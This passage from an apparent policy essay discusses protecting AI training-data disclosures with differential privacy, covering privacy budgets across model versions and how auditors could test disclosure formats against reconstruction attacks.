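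Protecting individual documents barely reduces the table's accuracy, but it also hides almost nothing that a developer cares about, because the table would still show the domain mixture almost exactly. It wouldn't protect suppliers either. The guarantee weakens with each document a supplier contributes, and a supplier of 150 billion tokens contributes at least 1.5 million documents. At that scale, the guarantee no longer prevents a rival from becoming virtually certain whether the supplier contributed.

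A safety analyst would learn very little from a published total with enough noise added to protect a supplier. The noise would exceed 150 billion tokens in more than a third of cases and would push the total below zero in about 7 percent.

Between these extremes, a developer with hundreds of small suppliers, none providing more than 1 billion tokens, can protect every one of them with an average error of 1 billion tokens. It could ask the few large suppliers for permission to publish and leave them out of the guarantee. But protecting contributors, whichever ones the developer chooses, does not hide the mixture, because the mixture is a property of the whole dataset. Hiding it requires a different method, such as the bins that Lin and colleagues proposed.

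### A budget across model versions

Under differential privacy, privacy losses add up across publications. If a supplier's text is in ten models and the developer publishes a table for each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee weakens to ε = 10. For example, a rival could average ten separately noisy figures for the same unchanged total of 300 billion tokens, which would reduce the typical error (the standard deviation) from 212 billion tokens to 67 billion. A developer whose data hasn't changed should therefore reprint the old noisy figure instead of adding new noise.

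In their 2017 paper for federal statistical agencies, Abowd and colleagues described how an office could set a total privacy-loss budget for everything it plans to publish from a dataset. It would spend more of the budget on the statistics that matter most and accept larger errors in the rest. A developer could do the same across its models. With a total budget of ε = 1, divided equally, the average error in each table would be:

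| Versions the budget must cover | ε for each version | Error when protecting a document | Error when protecting a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 tokens | 150 billion tokens |
| 4 | 0.25 | 400,000 tokens | 600 billion tokens |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 million tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |

The budget is easy to keep for documents. Even in the tenth version, the error in a virology row of 5 billion tokens could be only about 0.02 percent. Adding rows would not use more of the budget, as long as each document belongs to only one row. But the budget was already inadequate for large suppliers with a single version, and each new version makes the problem worse.

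A budget would also require developers to decide in advance how many models will use a supplier's text, and to stop publishing figures about that text when the budget runs out. Developers don't work this way now. Everything else they release about the data would count against the budget, including forms for regulators and results that researchers take out of a secure room. An exact figure has no finite ε, so one precise number in a court filing could break the guarantee for that supplier. Rounded figures and ranges have no finite ε either, because a single document can push a total over a boundary. They can still be safe in practice, but developers have to test them to show it.

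The budget also can't account for what rivals infer from the model itself, unless the developer trained the model with differential privacy too.

Differential privacy is a poor fit for most developers. It protects documents that a short table barely exposes, and it can't protect a dominant supplier without making the figure useless. A developer that publishes ranges could still usefully borrow the idea of a running account, by listing every figure it has released about each supplier and checking any new table against the whole list.

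### How to test a disclosure format

In the census dispute, the Bureau's early results persuaded few critics because they lacked a baseline, and Muralidhar's reconstructions left open whether the differences between them mattered to an attacker. Anyone testing a disclosure format should settle both points before starting. An auditor with confidential access would list the secrets, such as each supplier's contribution, and state how close an estimate must come to do harm. For supplier contributions, within ten percent would be a reasonable starting threshold.

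Software can do much of the work by calculating the smallest and largest values of each secret that fit everything public, including earlier tables, regulatory forms and announced deals. Abowd and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to find which blocks had only one solution. If the range for supplier A is as narrow as 145 to 155 billion tokens, the format fails. The auditor should repeat the calculation for each supplier, adding the figure that supplier already knows, and then for pairs of suppliers that might share their figures.

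A wide range doesn't prove that the table is safe, because an attacker may know that some values in the range are much more likely than others. The auditor should therefore also hire two teams to attack the table. One team would get the table and all the public background. The other would get the same background and a version of the table the auditor had recalculated without the target supplier. If the first team did clearly better, the difference would measure the harm done by including that supplier. This comparison makes no sense for the developer's mixture, because the mixture is the total, so in that case the second team should get only the public background.

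The auditor should report results separately for unusual suppliers and unusual choices of data, because an average over all suppliers could hide the failures that matter, just as the national match rates hid the people most at risk. The teams should also know exactly how the developer protected the table. Jarmin and colleagues recommend disclosing the method because outsiders can then check that an office applied it correctly, and because a method that relies on secrecy may fail once someone works it out.

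A test of whether protected statistics can be reversed should cover at least four successive releases of a table, with one supplier joining, another leaving and a filter changing. Comparing releases is among the easiest ways to attack a short table.

Researchers could run a first test without using anyone's trade secrets. They could take Olmo 3's published data, divide part of it among invented suppliers of very different sizes, and write fictional press reports about some of the deals. They would then publish the same data in four forms: exact totals, a table with some cells withheld, ranges, and figures with added noise. Anyone could try to recover the hidden figures from each form. Because the researchers would know the true figures, they could score every attempt and publish the answers afterwards.

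A format that passed would be safe only against what the attackers knew at the time. Before each new release, the auditor would need to repeat the calculation with whatever deals, lawsuits and leaks had become public since the last one.
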